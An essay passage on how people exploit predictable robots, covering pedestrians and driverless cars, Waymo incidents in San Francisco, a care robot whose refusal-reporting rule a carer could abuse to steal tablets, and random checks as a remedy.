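Whether a care robot needs an opaque model probably depends on the stage of the decision. Working out whether a patient mumbled "no" or "later" is speech recognition, for which an opaque network may well be the best tool. Choosing whether to remind the patient, accept the answer or send a message depends on a few facts, such as which drug it is and how many doses the patient has missed. Simple models do well on this kind of data, and the Andersons' medicine robot made the choice using a learned principle short enough to read. A manufacturer that says its robot must be opaque to be accurate should therefore have to show which stage needs the opaque model.

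### Taking advantage of a predictable robot

People who can predict what a robot will do can also use that knowledge to thwart its purpose. Adam Millard-Ball, who studies urban transport, analysed the best-known case in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018). When a pedestrian and a driver approach the same crossing, each wants the other to wait, as in the game of chicken. Pedestrians often give way even where they have priority, because the driver may be drunk, distracted or unwilling to stop. If the car is automated and they know it will always stop for them, they can step out whenever they like.

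The known limit can change whether it is sensible to step in front of a car. Suppose a pedestrian would accept a one in a million chance of being hit to save ten seconds. It is sensible to wait if one human driver in 10,000 would fail to stop, but to walk if the figure for automated cars is one in 100 million. The pedestrian can decide this without foreseeing the car's route or speed, knowing only that it won't run anyone over, which is the limit everybody wants it to have.

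Millard-Ball thought this could make automated cars slow and unattractive in city centres, but could also help make those neighbourhoods better places to walk. Pedestrians whom the car's owner accuses of exploiting it may only be getting the priority that the law already gave them.

Incidents on real streets show that people can exploit driverless cars, but there is less evidence of how often they do. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco immobilised driverless taxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. The following year, two men there stood in front of a Waymo taxi and asked the woman inside for her phone number. The caution that protects pedestrians kept the car from moving, which trapped her. In 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Waymo had made its cars drive more assertively.

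An earlier field experiment found little sign of exploitation. In 2016, Dirk Rothenbücher and colleagues hid a driver inside a costume that looked like a car seat and observed 67 people who met the apparently driverless car at a crosswalk or traffic circle. Pedestrians mostly dealt with it smoothly, except when it moved forward just as they were about to cross. But they were meeting the car for the first time and had no chance to learn that it would always give way, while Millard-Ball's argument is about people who have learned this.

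The people who live with a care robot can easily learn its habits. If it notifies the nurse only after a patient refuses the same dose twice, she can refuse once, then say "all right, leave it there" and throw the pill away. A competent adult who does this may just be using the rule to keep control of her own treatment, which is part of the reason for telling her the rule. It would be much worse if a hired carer noticed that the robot never reports refused painkillers. The carer could steal the tablets and tell the robot that the patient didn't want them. The manufacturer's test on 1,000 refusals would not have counted this as an error, because nobody in the test was trying to cheat.

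This is compatible with Askell and Carlsmith's view that rules make a model harder to manipulate, because they have manipulation by argument in mind. If the robot follows a fixed rule, the carer can't talk it out of reporting a second refusal, but can still control what it sees. A robot that used its judgement might notice that the patient refuses painkillers only on one carer's shifts, but a persuasive carer might also convince it that the reason was innocent.

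Random checks are a better remedy than making the robot's treatment of patients erratic, which would take predictability away from the patient as well as the thief. The nurse could tell everyone that she will count the tablets on about one day in ten, without saying which days. A carer who steals on 20 days then has only a 12% chance of never stealing on a day when she counts. The patient knows the odds of a count and what the nurse will do on those days, and the robot still responds to the patient's refusals in the same way.
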